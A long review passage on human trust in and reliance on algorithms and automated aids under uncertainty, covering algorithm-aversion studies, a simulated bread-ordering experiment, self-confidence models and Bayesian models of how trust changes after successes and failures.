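Whether it is right to choose the human over the algorithm depends on what errors cost. In the constructed unpredictable task, if a perfect forecast wins £10 and any other forecast wins nothing, the human is the right choice, because the human wins half the time and the algorithm never wins. If each unit of error costs £1 instead, the algorithm costs £9 per forecast and the human costs £12.50 on average. If the cost grows with the square of the error, the human costs nearly four times as much as the algorithm (312.5 against 81).

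Some real decisions are all-or-nothing, like the prize. A torpedo, for example, either hits or misses. Dietvorst suggests that people who often face winner-takes-all rewards may start to judge forecasts in general by the same standard. That would be a mistake for a shop, which loses money on every unsold or missing item. In one inventory-ordering experiment, however, people used the machine more when demand was less predictable. A driver in fog should worry most about large errors, since overestimating a distance by 5 metres may be harmless, while overestimating it by 50 could cause a crash.

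In the number-machine study, each unit of error cost the same amount, so the preference lost people money. Their final forecasts would have earned an average of about 7 cents less than the model's. Someone who enjoys being exactly right might reasonably accept that loss. The same choice is harder to defend when a doctor or an investment manager makes it, because somebody else bears the loss.

One of the 2015 experiments varied what counted as success. The researchers paid some people for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth, others for each forecast within 20, and the rest according to their average error. People with the 20-percentile target were the least likely to choose the model, though the difference from the 5-percentile group was borderline significant. They were no less confident in the model than the others, but they were more confident in themselves. The easier target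 seems to have reduced reliance on the model by raising people's self-confidence.

In the large airline experiment, the model was exactly right about 12 per cent of the time and the participants about 4 per cent, so even someone who cared only about perfect forecasts should have chosen the model.

People also make a mistake if they compare the algorithm with an ideal instead of with the alternative. Chicago Booth describes a study in which people learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal and stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. The algorithm's shortfall doesn't justify choosing a worse forecaster if neither can reach the goal.

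Dietvorst gives a similar example in a talk for Chicago Booth. Blackjack players can buy a card that lists the best move in every situation. Players who follow it still lose about as many hands as they win, and Dietvorst says people quickly stop using it. But luck affects players without the card just as much, so a disappointing run of hands is a poor reason to give it up.

Better technology will not stop forecasts from disappointing people, because even the best possible forecast of a random outcome will often be wrong. Designers could instead make forecasts that are exactly right more often. In the number-machine study, such a model attracted more users than a steady model with the same average error, but its average squared error was twice as large (2 against 1). The change would therefore increase use but also lead to larger mistakes, which would be a bad trade-off for a car that estimates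 distances in fog.

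## When uncertainty lowers trust but raises use

Dietvorst and Bharti's participants turned away from an algorithm as outcomes became harder to predict. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024), people running a simulated bread shop instead followed an AI more often when demand was erratic, but they finished the experiment trusting it less. If the bread-shop results hold up, uncertainty can move trust and reliance in opposite directions.

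### Ordering bread against random demand

The participants were 609 college graduates from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 516 received suggestions from an AI and 93 worked without one. Each had to decide how many loaves to order every day before knowing that day's demand. For about half, demand was equally likely to be any number from 450 to 550. For the rest, it could be anything from 50 to 950. Average demand was 500 in both conditions. Nobody told the participants these ranges, so they had to judge the spread from the demand they saw.

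People did three practice rounds, five rounds on their own, 30 rounds with the AI and then ten more without it. In each round with the AI, they entered their own order, saw the AI's suggestion and chose between the two. They rated their trust in AI from 1 to 7 before the task and again at the end, and their bonus grew with their profits.

| | Demand 450–550 | Demand 50–950 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the task | 4.41 | 4.47 |
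| Trust at the end | 4.82 | 3.82 |
| Rounds in which people followed the AI | 37.5% | 48.3% |
| Extra profit from always following it | 3% | 27% |

Trust rose slightly when demand was steady and fell when it was erratic, leaving a gap of a full point. Yet the share of rounds in which people had followed the AI was about 11 percentage points higher when demand was erratic.

Trust and use were related in this experiment. Among people with the same kind of demand and the same initial trust, those who followed the AI in ten percentage points more of the rounds rated their trust in it about 0.3 points higher at the end. A researcher who had studied only one level of demand might have concluded that trust ratings were a fair guide to use. But using those ratings to judge which group used the AI more would have led to the wrong conclusion.

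The last row of the table shows that people with erratic demand had much more to gain from the AI, so they may have followed it more for that reason, regardless of how they felt about the uncertainty. People with steady demand also had little reason to switch to the AI's suggestion. If someone planned to order 510 loaves and the AI suggested 520, the choice hardly mattered.

### Why a good order can look like a bad one

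The bread task is a version of what economists call the newsvendor problem, in which the best order is usually not the best forecast of demand. Suppose a loaf costs the shop £1, sells for £4 and is worthless the next day. (These prices are invented for illustration.) An unsold loaf loses £1, while a missing loaf loses a profit of £3, so the shop should order more than it expects to sell. The best order is the number of loaves that demand will stay below with probability

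(4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75.

That is 525 loaves when demand runs from 450 to 550, and 725 when it runs from 50 to 950.

When demand is steady, a shop that always orders 500 loaves, the average demand, makes an average of £1,450 a day. The best order makes £1,462.50, less than 1 per cent more. When demand is erratic, ordering 500 makes £1,050 and the best order makes £1,162.50, about 11 per cent more. Good advice is therefore worth more when demand varies widely, which helps explain the difference between 3 and 27 per cent in the experiment.

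However, ordering 500 earns more than the best order on about 56 per cent of days, whether demand is steady or erratic. On those days, the best order earns up to £25 less with steady demand and up to £225 less with erratic demand. It makes up for this with larger gains on the other days. A manager who judges the AI one day at a time will see its order do worse than 500 more often than better, and sometimes much worse if demand is erratic.

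Altintas and colleagues suspect people made this mistake, judging the AI by how close its order came to the day's demand. One group saw the AI's total profit alongside their own throughout. With erratic demand, their trust averaged 4.48 at the end, compared with 3.49 among people who saw the suggestions with no explanation or profit comparison. They also followed the AI slightly more often, in 55 per cent of rounds compared with 50. Showing people the profit comparison seems to have prevented much of the loss of trust.

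### The gap in use closed

The difference in use shrank during the experiment. Altintas and colleagues fitted a straight line to it, which falls by about 1.1 percentage points a round. They describe 33 points as an average difference, but that is the value the line would have in round 0. The fitted difference was about 27 points in round 6, when the AI first appeared. It reached zero around round 30 and had reversed slightly by round 35, the last round with the AI.

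The estimates imply that use fell from roughly 58 to 39 per cent of decisions when demand was erratic, and rose from roughly 31 to 44 per cent when it was steady. Use may have changed less evenly than this, because a straight-line estimate cannot show a sudden drop or a levelling off.

People gave their final trust rating after round 45, but the main result compares that rating with use averaged over rounds 6 to 35. Before the task, the two groups trusted AI about equally. The group with erratic demand then used it much more, but by the end, that group trusted it less and had been using it about as often as the other group.

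Among people with erratic demand, use may have started high and then fallen along with trust. Even then, trust would have been a poor guide to use, since a full point's difference in trust went with almost no difference in use in the last few rounds with the AI. But it is less clear that uncertainty lowered trust and raised use at the same time. Trust ratings every five rounds would have shown whether it did.

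### Trust minus self-confidence

People could trust a machine less and still use it more if their confidence in themselves fell even further. This idea comes from research on operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could control it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Lee and Moray suggested in 1992 that the choice depends on both trust in the controllers and self-confidence in manual control. Lee reported four experiments in a 1992 doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that tracked operators' trust, self-confidence and choices. Lee and Moray published a fuller account in 1994.

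In its simplest form, the rule is that a person uses the automation when

trust − self-confidence > 0.

Suppose a shop manager rates their trust in the AI and their self-confidence out of 10. When demand is steady, trust is 6 and self-confidence is 6.5, so the manager places their own order. When demand becomes erratic, trust falls to 5 and self-confidence falls further, to 4.5, so the manager follows the AI despite trusting it less.

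The same change can raise use across a group. Suppose five managers each use an AI only when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and the differences (trust minus self-confidence) are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. Two of them use the AI. If uncertainty lowers each manager's trust by 1 point and self-confidence by 2, every difference rises by 1 and three managers use it. If uncertainty instead lowers trust by 2 points and self-confidence by 1, every difference falls by 1 and only one manager uses it. Under this rule, predicting whether uncertainty will raise or lower use requires measuring its effect on both trust and self-confidence.

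Altintas and colleagues did not measure self-confidence, but inferred that erratic demand had made people less sure of their own decisions. One other result fits this account. People who learned step by step how the AI calculated its suggestions tended to follow them less than people who received no such explanation (40 against 45 per cent of rounds, a borderline difference). From participants' comments, the researchers concluded that some now believed they could do the calculation better themselves. Under Lee and Moray's rule, such a rise in self-confidence would reduce use of the AI. But comments gathered afterwards are weak evidence that erratic demand had lowered self-confidence by more than it lowered trust.

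Evidence for the rule is mixed. Patton describes a route-planning experiment by de Vries and colleagues (2003) whose results agreed with it. But Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) found that people who trusted automation less than themselves did not always work by hand, as a strict version of the rule would require. Patton also cites evidence from Moray and colleagues (2000) that a system's reliability affected trust but not self-confidence. If that is generally true, people should use a faulty machine less because they trust it less, but a harder task could lead them to use automation more because they are less confident in themselves. Fog that obscures the view of both the driver and the car's cameras would lower both trust and self-confidence.

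### When researchers did measure self-confidence

Two of Patton's experiments recorded self-confidence at different levels of difficulty. In one, 150 students dispatched trucks as the trucks filled up while also matching package codes. They could turn on an alert that signalled when a truck was full and was right in 13 of 15 cases. The harder version used codes made of similar-looking letters, and matching accuracy fell from 93 to 81 per cent.

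The students' confidence in dispatching trucks by hand hardly changed, at 6.55 out of 10 in the easy version and 6.33 in the hard one. Their trust in the alert and their use of it didn't change significantly either. Students who never turned the alert on had far more confidence in themselves than trust in it. These results fit the rule, since neither self-confidence nor use clearly changed when the task got harder. But the extra difficulty was in the package task, which the alert did not help with, so students may have seen no connection between that difficulty and the alert.

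In Patton's other experiment, the aid helped with the difficult task itself. People steered a ship around a screen and had to work out which of the other ships was hunting or shadowing them. The aid highlighted suspicious ships, and people could turn it on or off for each trial. Of the 86 people in the analysis, 41 first chose whether to use it both with 2 other ships on the screen and with 15.

For these 41 people, average trust was 3.20 with 2 ships and 3.21 with 15. Self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43, and use of the aid rose from 45 per cent of trials to just over 70. In the other group, who first saw 15 and 28 ships, neither self-confidence nor use differed significantly between those two ship counts.

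The aid probably also became less accurate as the number of ships increased. In Patton's earlier experiment, the same aid correctly highlighted the hostile ship on 89 per cent of trials with 5 ships and 62 per cent with 20. People therefore seem to have turned to a less accurate aid because they performed even worse on their own. That may have been sensible, and they did it even though their trust in the aid had not increased.

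This is better evidence for the self-confidence explanation than the bread experiment, since self-confidence fell. But trust did not fall, so it doesn't show the combination of lower trust and higher use. The rule also predicted individual choices only weakly. Trust minus self-confidence correlated with use at 0.32, which accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation between people's choices. Self-confidence alone did nearly as well (−0.28) and trust alone did much worse (0.12). The number of ships predicted use even after Patton allowed for both ratings, so a harder task may encourage people to use an aid for reasons beyond its effect on their self-confidence.

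Patton also describes experiments from the 1990s by Victor Riley, an engineer who studied when people choose to use automation. Riley found that people's self-confidence influenced their choice, even though it was a poor guide to how well they did the task. Task difficulty did not seem to affect the choice. But according to Patton, Riley changed so many variables at once that the effect of any one is hard to identify. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley concluded that trust, workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but that use is hard to predict because these factors interact and people differ widely.

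### Harder tasks and more advice

A trip-planning experiment found higher reliance without any change in trust. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) had 258 people plan trips with help from an AI. Participants looked for the best plan given factors such as budget, travel time and means of transport (*Data underlying the publication*). The researchers varied how much information the task involved (complexity) and how unpredictable its outcome was (uncertainty).

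When trips were complex and uncertain, people relied more on the AI but were worse at telling when to rely on it and when to rely on themselves. Their trust did not differ significantly. Salimzadeh and colleagues summarise these results for complexity and uncertainty together, so the rise in reliance is not clear evidence about uncertainty alone. A traveller with many connections to compare might want help even if every train were certain to run on time.

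The fall in appropriate reliance shows that higher use is not necessarily an improvement. Following the bread shop's AI more often helped because its judgments were nearly always better than the user's. But when an AI sometimes recommends a bad trip, users have to spot the mistake, and they are presumably worse at this when the right answer is hard to see.

Experiments with aids that are always present had similar results. In four that Patton cites, published between 2004 and 2011, people depended more on automation when the task was harder. In Liang and colleagues' experiment with moving dots, people also asked for more advice on hard patterns, when it made sense to follow it.

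An experiment by Schwark and colleagues (2010), which Patton also describes, comes closer to isolating self-doubt. The researchers told people that some trials would be difficult, whether or not they were, and people agreed with an automated aid more often on those trials. A false warning about difficulty does not make the evidence worse or the aid better, so the increase probably came from what people believed about the task. However, the researchers did not check whether people had found those trials harder. Patton tried to change how difficult a screen of 15 ships seemed by first showing people either 2 or 28 ships. This did not change how difficult the 15 ships seemed, and use of the aid did not differ significantly.

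Not every experiment finds that use of an aid rises steadily with difficulty. Patton tested displays of 5 to 20 ships and found no overall effect of difficulty on the choice to use the aid. Only a separate comparison of the two extremes showed a difference, from 52 to 63 per cent of trials. *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (2024), which used a college-admissions forecasting task with two levels of difficulty, found that reliance on the model depended on both the task's difficulty and the model's uncertainty. An experiment that raises both at once could find more reliance or less.

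People's readiness to take advice from a machine also depends on what they compare it with. Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019) asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then let them revise their guess after seeing advice. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was almost exactly right. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The preference for algorithms weakened in another experiment, when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

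Logg and colleagues point out that someone who rejects an algorithm's advice may distrust algorithms or may trust their own judgement too much. They found, for example, that people who made forecasts for a living relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Professionals have good reason to be self-confident in general, but their confidence can make them less accurate when the advice is better than their own estimate.

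Like self-confidence, the way a machine presents its predictions can affect people's willingness to use it separately from their trust in it. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), 51 gig drivers used an AI tool that recommended work schedules. With more finely divided predictions and cautious wording, drivers said they were more willing to rely on the tool, even when their trust was low. Their stated willingness may not match what they did on the road.

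### Why people rejected forecasts but followed bread orders

Dietvorst and Bharti studied reliance, as did Altintas and colleagues, and in both cases the algorithm was better on average. Their opposite results therefore can't be explained just by one study measuring trust and the other reliance.

The tasks differed in what people could gain. In ordinary forecasting, random variation makes the algorithm's advantage harder to see. In the bread shop, wider variation made good orders more valuable, so following the AI would have added 27 per cent to profits, compared with 3 per cent when variation was narrower. People who responded to the likely benefit could therefore have used an algorithm less in the forecasting experiment and more in the bread shop, even if they felt the same about uncertainty in both.

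Seeing the AI make errors may also have mattered. The shop managers had never seen its orders before round 6. On the fitted line, erratic demand raised use by an average of about 24 percentage points in the first five rounds with the AI, but lowered it by about 3 in the last five. An experiment that stopped after the first five rounds would have missed this change, which fits Dietvorst and colleagues' earlier finding that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err.

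But the managers were also learning about demand. After 20 or 30 rounds, those facing erratic demand may have felt more able to choose an order without help. Use could then have fallen because their self-confidence recovered, because their trust declined, or for both reasons. The low trust ratings at the end make some loss of trust likely, but they do not show when it happened or whether it caused the fall in use.

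Knowledge of the spread could have had a similar effect. Someone who knows that outcomes are random also knows that no algorithm can foresee them. The managers did not know how demand arose, and some may have hoped the AI had found a pattern they had missed. That hope would have raised use at first and faded as the AI's orders kept missing the day's demand. Altintas and colleagues did not give any group the true range, so their results cannot confirm this.

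The format of the choice is a less convincing explanation. In Dietvorst's number-machine experiment, people chose once between their own forecast and the model's, while the shop managers chose 30 times and could alternate. A person who leans slightly towards their own judgement will reject the algorithm in a single choice but may still follow it in nearly half of 30 rounds. Repetition could therefore make people look more willing to use an algorithm, but it doesn't explain why the shop managers used it more when demand was erratic, since those with steady demand also chose 30 times.

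Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, studied a third kind of task in two experiments, in which 208 and 163 people decided whether to close a school because of expected snow. The forecasts were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time. The errors came from the difficulty of predicting the weather in the first experiment and from faults in the algorithm in the second. Overall, as most people would expect, participants trusted the more reliable forecasts more and depended on them more, though not as much as they should have.

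In Short's task, trust and reliance rose and fell together when forecast quality changed. In the bread shop, however, erratic demand made the AI's suggestions look worse but also made them more valuable.

An experimenter could remove that difference in value by changing what the shop pays for bread. Suppose a loaf sells for £4 in both conditions but costs the shop £0.80 when demand is steady and £1.60 when it is erratic. The best orders are then 530 and 590 loaves, and each would add £18 a day on average compared with always ordering 500. If people still followed the AI more when demand was erratic, the size of the benefit could not easily explain it. The experimenter could use regular ratings of trust and self-confidence to test whether Lee and Moray's rule did.

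## How people learn a system's reliability from noisy results

The bread-shop managers who faced erratic demand used the AI less over the rounds, even though its advice was good. In an uncertain task, good advice can lead to a bad result, so a single result is weak evidence of how reliable the system is.

Suppose a good route planner gets a driver to work on time on 70 per cent of days and a poor one does so on 60 per cent, because traffic matters more than the choice of route. A driver who thinks the planner is equally likely to be good or poor, and then arrives late, should lower their estimate of the chance that it is good from 50 to 43 per cent. If traffic were so predictable that a good planner succeeded on 95 per cent of days, while a poor one still succeeded on 60 per cent, the same late arrival should lower the estimate to 11 per cent.

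More results help, but slowly. If a system is right about 75 per cent of the time, the standard error of its success rate over 30 trials is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 30) = 0.079,

or about 8 percentage points. A 70 per cent reliable aid will be right 21 times in 30 on average, and an 80 per cent reliable one 24 times. Someone who tries to tell them apart by counting successes will be wrong about one time in four. Cutting that to one time in twenty takes about 200 trials.

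*Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found that participants in a virtual-reality experiment judged a robot's reliability before they had enough evidence.

### A Bayesian model of trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model of how trust changes with each result. They wanted it to fit three earlier findings: trust depends on its level a moment before, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience.

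The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. They work like running totals of good and bad experience, and the predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

trust = α / (α + β)

A success adds wˢ to α, and a failure adds wᶠ to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's attitude before seeing any results. These starting values, wˢ and wᶠ can all differ from person to person.

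Take someone who starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and for whom a success adds 1 and a failure adds 2. (These values are invented for illustration.)

| Result | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Success | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Success | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Success | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Failure | 9 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Success | 10 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Success | 11 | 6 | 0.65 |
| Success | 12 | 6 | 0.67 |
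| Failure | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |

The system has been right six times out of eight, and trust has returned to its starting level. The first failure lowered trust by 9 points and the second by 7, because each new result counts for less as the number of results grows. After 100 results at the same success rate, another failure would lower trust by less than 1 point.

If the system's reliability r stays constant, trust eventually settles at

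r × wˢ / (r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ).

For a 75 per cent reliable system and the weights above, trust would settle at 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60. With equal weights, it would settle at 0.75, the same as the reliability.

A success raises trust by wˢβ / (D(D + wˢ)) and a failure lowers it by wᶠα / (D(D + wᶠ)), where D = α + β. A failure can therefore change trust more than a success does, either because its weight is larger or because α is larger than β, which means that trust is above one half. Even with equal weights, if a person's trust is 0.75, a failure lowers it three times as much as a success raises it. This is reasonable, since a failure is more surprising and so more informative when the person expects success.

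Guo and Yang tested a model that predicts a person's trust, using data from 39 people who each steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. An automatic detector that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable helped them find the threats. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model learned from a person's first ten ratings and then from every tenth one, and its predictions were typically off by 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. An adapted version of Lee and Moray's older model, which treats trust as a weighted sum of earlier trust, performance and faults, was off by 0.10.

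For most participants, the fitted model gave failures more weight than successes. But it did not fit everyone well, as some people's trust swung widely throughout and four participants reported almost no trust regardless of what the drones did. The model also assumes that every result is clearly a success or a failure and that the user immediately learns which, but this is often not the case in uncertain tasks.

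### How one piece of advice changes trust

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) looked more closely at what people react to. Seventy-five participants studied 150 pictures, then tried to identify the one they had seen in each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose alone, received a recommendation from an aid that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

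| Own first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes this kind of pattern as overweighting visible failures. But the Beta model produces the same ratio when it weights right and wrong advice equally and trust is around 75. Average trust after the last trial was 57, 74 and 82 in the three reliability groups, so most of the difference could come from people who expected the aid to be right and learned sensibly when it wasn't.

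Among people whose first answer was right, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right. Yang and colleagues call this *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of how good it was. Right advice raised trust by similar amounts whether the final answer was right or wrong.

In classic studies of outcome bias, the same decision turns out well or badly by luck. In this experiment, the outcome depended on the participants' own choices. They ended up wrong when they gave up a correct answer to follow the aid's wrong advice, and right when they ignored it. People probably followed the aid when they trusted it more, so their trust had further to fall. The experiment shows that people forgive an error that did them no harm, but not that they blame an aid for bad luck, because the advice was wrong in both cases.

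Trust also depended on whether people had been right without help. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when their own answer had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when their own answer had been right (by 5.0 points, against 4.2 when it had been wrong), but that difference was borderline. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, cite a related finding that people judge automation more harshly for failing at easy tasks than at hard ones.

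Uncertainty may not always lower trust. An automated system makes more errors on a hard task, but people who find the task hard themselves may lose less trust in the system after each error.

### When recent results count more

The order of results affects people's trust in a system, but it doesn't affect final trust in the Beta model, where six successes and two failures give 0.60 in any sequence.

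In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) compared several models of learning using three experiments with 240 students. The students classified ships with help from an automated aid, saw whether its advice had been right, and estimated the probability that its next classification would be correct. This estimate is a judgement of reliability, which is one part of trust. In seven of the eight conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning.

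A version of the Beta model that gave every result equal weight did badly. Among participants whose data clearly favoured one model, it was the best for at most 9 per cent in any condition, according to *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* The most successful model overall used a rule that corrects the old estimate by a fraction k of the latest surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

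where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The model runs this rule twice, once with a small k (0.01 to 0.04 on average, depending on the condition) and once with a larger one (0.11 to 0.44). It uses the slow estimate unless the two drift far apart, which suggests that the aid has changed.

One failure lowers an estimate of 80 per cent to about 78 if the learning rate k is 0.03, and to 52 if k is 0.35. The fast estimate responds quickly to a real fault, but it also reacts to noise. For an aid that is always 80 per cent reliable, the slow estimate would wander by about 5 points either side of the truth and the fast one by about 18. A user who learns at the fast rate will repeatedly lose trust in an aid that hasn't changed.

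Neuroscientists similarly distinguish *expected uncertainty*, the unreliability a person already knows about, from *unexpected uncertainty*, which arises when results contradict what the person has learned. In *Neural correspondence to spectrum of environmental uncertainty in multiple-cue probability judgment system*, Chang, Seong and Yi (2025) recorded the brain activity of 19 people who used five arrows to predict where a light bulb would appear. The arrows were misleading on 0, 10 or 50 per cent of trials. Brain responses at 50 per cent differed from those in the other conditions, and the researchers inferred that people had distrusted the arrows and stopped using them. But the study did not measure trust, and ignoring the arrows would be sensible anyway, because arrows that mislead half the time in a two-way choice give no useful information.

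### When the aid improves or gets worse

Changing an aid's reliability during an experiment tests more directly whether trust follows performance. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), 98 people judged whether images of coloured squares were mostly blue or mostly orange. The true split was 51 to 49. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent in steps of ten points, with 50 trials at each step. For the other, it fell from 100 to 50. Participants rated their trust every ten trials and never learned which answers were correct.

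Trust fell in both groups. It started high and dropped after a delay in the group with the failing aid, and declined steadily in the group with the improving aid, even after the aid became perfect. Yet participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability in both groups, so they were probably still using its advice.

*Most people don't trust automation*, the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab's account of its own results, suggests that people learned early to disregard the improving aid and then stopped checking it. Without feedback, they had no other way to notice that it had got better. A second experiment seems to support this. When 49 new participants used an aid that started at 70 per cent reliability and reached 100 per cent by the fourth block, their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. However, in the first block they trusted their aid less than the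 earlier group had trusted one that was guessing, so a bad first impression can't be the whole explanation.

The lack of feedback may matter more than it seems, because people who never see the right answer can only compare the aid's answers with their own. If their errors are independent of the aid's, someone who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with a guessing aid on 50 per cent of trials and with a perfect aid on 70 per cent. Each ten-point improvement in the aid's accuracy raises agreement by only 4 points, while the standard error over 50 trials is about 7 points. If this person is overconfident and blames the aid for every disagreement, they will judge even a perfect aid to be only 70 per cent reliable. They will underestimate a good aid more on harder tasks, because they will disagree with it more often.

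*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) examined trust in advisers who differed in bias. With feedback after every trial, people gave the most informative adviser the highest trust ratings. Without feedback, they rated an adviser who shared their own bias above an unbiased one.

### Steady trust and changing reliance

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the task but had participants answer before seeing the advice, then let them revise their answer. This allowed the researchers to measure reliance by how often people switched when they disagreed with the aid. The analysis covered 80 people, who again received no feedback.

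This time, trust stayed level in both groups and did not differ between them. Reliance appeared to follow the aid's reliability, rising by about 2 percentage points per block in one group and falling by about 3 in the other. The difference between these trends was significant, although neither trend was significant alone.

Reliance could follow reliability in this way even if nobody learned anything about the aid. Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time. When the aid disagrees, they switch to its answer 30 per cent of the time if their first answer was right and 50 per cent if it was wrong, because they tend to feel less sure of wrong answers. If the aid is guessing, the person is right in 70 per cent of disagreements, so they switch in 36 per cent of disagreements overall. If the aid is perfect, the person is wrong in every disagreement, so they switch in 50 per cent. Reliance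 rises by 14 points even though the person's opinion of the aid and willingness to follow it haven't changed.

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) then gave another 80 participants feedback after every trial. Trust didn't follow reliability, although they had expected it to.

| Experiment | Order of each trial | Feedback | Trust | Use of the aid |
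|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | Advice, image, answer | None | Fell in both groups | Not measured directly |
| Holland and colleagues | Image, answer, advice, final answer | None | Level, no difference between groups | Followed reliability |
| Holland and Neyedli | Image, advice, answer | Every trial | Level, but higher in the group that started with a perfect aid | Not measured directly |

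Neither experiment provided feedback, so feedback cannot explain why trust fell in the first and stayed level in the second. Holland and colleagues suspect that the order of events made the difference. A person who has already committed to an answer may see the advice as a second opinion, while a person who sees the advice first may keep noticing that the image doesn't seem to match it. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* reports that the timing of advice made no difference to accuracy in a deepfake-detection task, but timing might still affect trust.

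The participants differed too. Most of Rittenberg's were psychology students, while Holland's were online workers. Holland's team excluded anyone whose first answers were right less than 56.7 per cent of the time, which left people better able to judge the aid for themselves. The second experiment also used a stricter significance test, so it could have missed a modest decline.

In the third experiment, a perfect start had a lasting advantage, which suggests that early results carry extra weight. Strickland and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because they asked a different question. Their students estimated the probability that the next piece of advice would be right, which invites attention to the latest result, while Holland and Neyedli's participants rated a general statement that they could trust the system. The evidence for the advantage may also be weaker than it looks, because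 the test has 452 degrees of freedom for 80 people, which suggests that it treated repeated ratings from one person as if they came from different people.

### How trust recovers after an error

In the Beta model, the number of successes needed to undo one failure is

(wᶠ / wˢ) × trust / (1 − trust),

where trust is the level before the failure. With failures weighted twice as heavily as successes, it takes 4.5 successes on average to return to a trust of 0.69, and 18 to return to 0.90. An 80 per cent reliable system produces only four successes for every failure, so it cannot hold such a person's trust at either level.

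An apology may help trust recover faster after a failure. In a simulated construction task described in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot that delivered materials rose from 65 to 77 after a success and fell to 57 after a failure. When the robot apologised and displayed a sad face, trust rose to 66, recovering 44 per cent of the loss. In another task, trust recovered 38 per cent of the loss. Some of the recovery might have happened without the apology.

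*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* cites an experiment in which an automated car's malfunction temporarily lowered people's trust unless they had been told the odds of a malfunction beforehand. For people who knew the odds, the same malfunction was not evidence that the car was worse than they had thought.

### Does uncertainty itself erode trust?

Noise can lower trust even in someone who doesn't mind uncertainty. An AI might always recommend the best available action, with that action succeeding 95 per cent of the time in a predictable task and 75 per cent in an unpredictable one. A user who counts every bad result as the AI's failure, and weights failures twice as heavily as successes, will settle at a trust of 0.90 in the predictable task and 0.60 in the unpredictable one, even though the recommendations are equally good in both.

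The best evidence for this indirect route is that showing the bread-shop managers the AI's total profit prevented much of their loss of trust, although demand was just as erratic. If unpredictability itself had destroyed their trust, seeing the profits should not have helped so much. Algorithm aversion after visible errors also fits this account, as does the way trust changes with each piece of right or wrong advice.

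It does not explain why trust in Rittenberg's improving aid fell as the aid made fewer mistakes. But those participants could not see the aid's mistakes and had little chance of working them out from images split 51:49.

If uncertainty lowers trust directly, the effect should appear before people have seen any results. In Dietvorst's 2015 experiments, people's initial confidence in the model was slightly higher for the more predictable task, but this is only weak evidence of a direct effect. So far, the case that uncertainty lowers trust by making good systems look bad is much stronger than the case that it lowers trust directly.

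## Danger, stress and workload

A driver who runs into fog on a busy motorway faces uncertainty, but also has less time to react and more to watch, and a crash at motorway speed could be fatal. Military decisions often combine the same pressures. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a US Air Force thesis (Daly, 2002), reproduces a list of typical features of decisions in the field, including uncertain and changing conditions, time stress and high stakes. If people rely on a machine more, or less, in such settings, any of these pressures could be the reason.

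These pressures can push reliance in different directions. Suppose a machine is wrong with probability p, and a person who checks its answer would notice an error with probability q. An unnoticed error costs L, and checking costs c in time or attention. Checking is worthwhile when

p × q × L > c.

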